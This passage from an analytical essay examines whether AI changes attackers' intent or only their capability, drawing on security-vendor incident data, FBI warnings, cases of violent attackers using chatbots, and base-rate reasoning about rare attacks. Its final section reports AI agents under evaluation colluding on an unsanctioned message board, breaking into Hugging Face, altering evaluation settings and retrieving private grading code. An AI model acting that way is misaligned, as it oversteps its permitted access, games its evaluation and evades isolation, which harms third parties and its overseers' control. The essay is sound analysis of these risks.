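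Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level, which is the best sign that defences are containing attacks after the initial break-in. But part of the reason may be that the additional attackers were less able, or less interested in going further. Sophos and Huntress, whose incident counts stayed flat, both sell round-the-clock monitoring, which might have protected their customers. However, Arctic Wolf and eSentire sell it too, and their counts rose by about two-thirds.

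Much of the possible offset doesn't depend on defenders using AI. The weaknesses in the NCSC's cases were already known, and most organisations could have fixed them with existing methods. The noise that agent software makes also helps defenders, though Martin reports that the NCSC warned future versions may be quieter. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth. If organisations fix or retire their oldest systems, some of the rise could be temporary.

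For now, investigators are in short supply, and a company that cannot find one may have intruders in its network for longer. This would increase the damage from each successful attack even if attackers were no more skilled than before.

### Existing groups and newcomers

Attacks can increase without more people wanting to attack. The same groups could be working faster, or people who already wanted to attack could have become able to. Motives would have changed only if people who previously had no wish to attack had begun to want to.

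There is good evidence that existing groups are using the new tools. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, and the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups have used the free attack software. State attackers had reasons to attack long before the software appeared. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that the NCSC linked hostile states to three-quarters of the attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure over the preceding year. The 200 attacks in the title took place from January to May 2026, before the software was released.

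There is much less evidence of newcomers. In its November alert, the FBI says the software lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, but this does not show how many beginners have done so.

The number of installations suggests wide interest. The developer removed the software from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies continued to spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a search covering June to late November that found 8,427 control panels exposed to the internet; 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and security testers, and one group can run several. If 1 in 20 panels each belonged to a different new attacker, there would be more than 400 new attackers, but the count doesn't show whether the true share is that high or close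 to zero.

Arrests would be more informative, because police could learn whether the suspects had attacked anyone before. The FBI announced no arrests with its December warning and did not identify any of the groups responsible. Even a large number of first-time offenders would not prove that motives had changed, since many could have wanted to commit such crimes for years. The growing number of risky accounts at Anthropic does not prove it either, for the same reason.

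Intent includes willingness as well as motive, so it can change while motives stay the same. In Japan's case, a foreign criminal who once ignored Japanese companies because of the language may now attack them with AI translation. The criminal still wants money, as before, but used to be almost entirely unwilling to attack a Japanese company. Even if the NCSC is right that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals, a Japanese company would therefore be wrong to assume that intent towards it is constant.

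### AI and planned violence

A few violent attackers are known to have consulted AI models while planning their attacks. Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The FBI said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had used an AI chat program for research. Neither case shows that AI gave the attacker a reason to be violent, or that he would have failed without it.

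In 2023 a London court heard that a chatbot companion had encouraged a man who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had already been trying to get near the royal family, so the chatbot may have strengthened an existing plan rather than prompted one. If encouragement from AI makes some people more willing to act, the same system can raise both intent and capability, and an analyst who holds intent constant would miss part of the effect.

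Individual cases can't show whether this is becoming more common. As more people use chatbots, more violent people will have chat histories, even if the number of violent people is falling. To detect an effect on motives, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use AI, or track how a person's plans changed over time.

### Why the records cannot show that intent is fixed

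In the earlier population example, 1% of 10,000 willing groups were able to attack, giving 100 attackers. If the number of attackers rises to 200, the able share may have doubled to 2%, or the number of willing groups may have doubled to 20,000. The number of willing groups may also have fallen to 5,000, with 4% of them able.

A stable count would not settle the question either. Better defences could be stopping as many attacks as new attackers add, or arrests could be removing experienced groups as quickly as newcomers replace them. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs separate evidence about either willingness or ability. If willingness depends on the expected chance of success, as it did for the thieves in the payroll example, even a correct estimate from last year may no longer hold.

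Biological attacks are too rare for us to detect a change in how often they happen. Suppose 50 people a year attempt one with AI's help, and each has a 1% chance of success. Over two years, the expected number of successful attacks is one, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none. If the number of people trying doubles to 100 a year, there is still a 13% chance of seeing none.

If each person trying has a 0.1% chance of success per year, the chance of seeing no successful attacks in two years is 90% with 50 people trying and 82% with 100. Two years without a successful attack would therefore be almost equally likely whether the number of people trying stayed the same or doubled. Failed attempts would provide more information, but people who fail in private have good reason not to disclose it.

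The lack of biological attacks doesn't show that few people want to carry them out, but it doesn't support the claim that AI is creating more such people either. AI companies could learn something about intent from how often users ask for help with weapons, including requests that the models refuse. This measure would be imperfect, because people are more likely to ask when they think the model can help.

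### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

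The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Investigators can compare an agent's written reasoning with its actions, but that reasoning may not fully explain the behaviour, so claims about motive are uncertain. Still, METR's finding suggests that the agents attacked Hugging Face because doing so seemed useful for their task, not because they wanted to harm it.

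The agents' victims included OpenAI, which operated them, as well as Hugging Face. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that on 19 July, five agents built on others' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

A threat model that counts only the human operator's intent fails in this case. Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face or itself. If intent is zero, Singer's equation gives a threat of zero, however capable the agents are. Yet the attack happened, and the agents' capability made it possible.

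An analyst could assign intent to the agents, but their apparent aim came from the task and the way OpenAI scored it, unlike a criminal group's long-standing wish for money. The same model might have behaved differently in a different evaluation. Training that makes agents more persistent can also make them more capable and more likely to look for ways around a restriction, so it would be hard to estimate intent and capability separately.

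Treating the break-in as an accident avoids having to decide what an agent wants. The analyst could estimate the number of runs, the chance that an agent exceeds its limits in each one, and the damage if it does. But this estimate usually assumes that the runs are independent. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining such an attack, about one would be expected to join, and the chance of close to 700 joining would be practically zero. When agents communicate, one agent's discovery can lead to a large attack, much as a shared method can spread among criminals, but faster. Unlike an ordinary accident, an agent looking for a way past a barrier also reacts to defences.

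The same difficulty could arise with criminals' agents. The FBI's warnings describe people who choose the targets and supervise the software, so human intent is still a reasonable guide to those attacks. But as groups leave more decisions to agents, an agent could go beyond what its operator wanted. A ransomware gang might avoid hospitals because attacking one would draw more police attention, but its agent might break into one anyway to complete its task. An estimate based on the gang's intentions would then understate the risk to hospitals.

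California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). That allegation concerns what OpenAI should have expected its agents to do, regardless of what the company intended.
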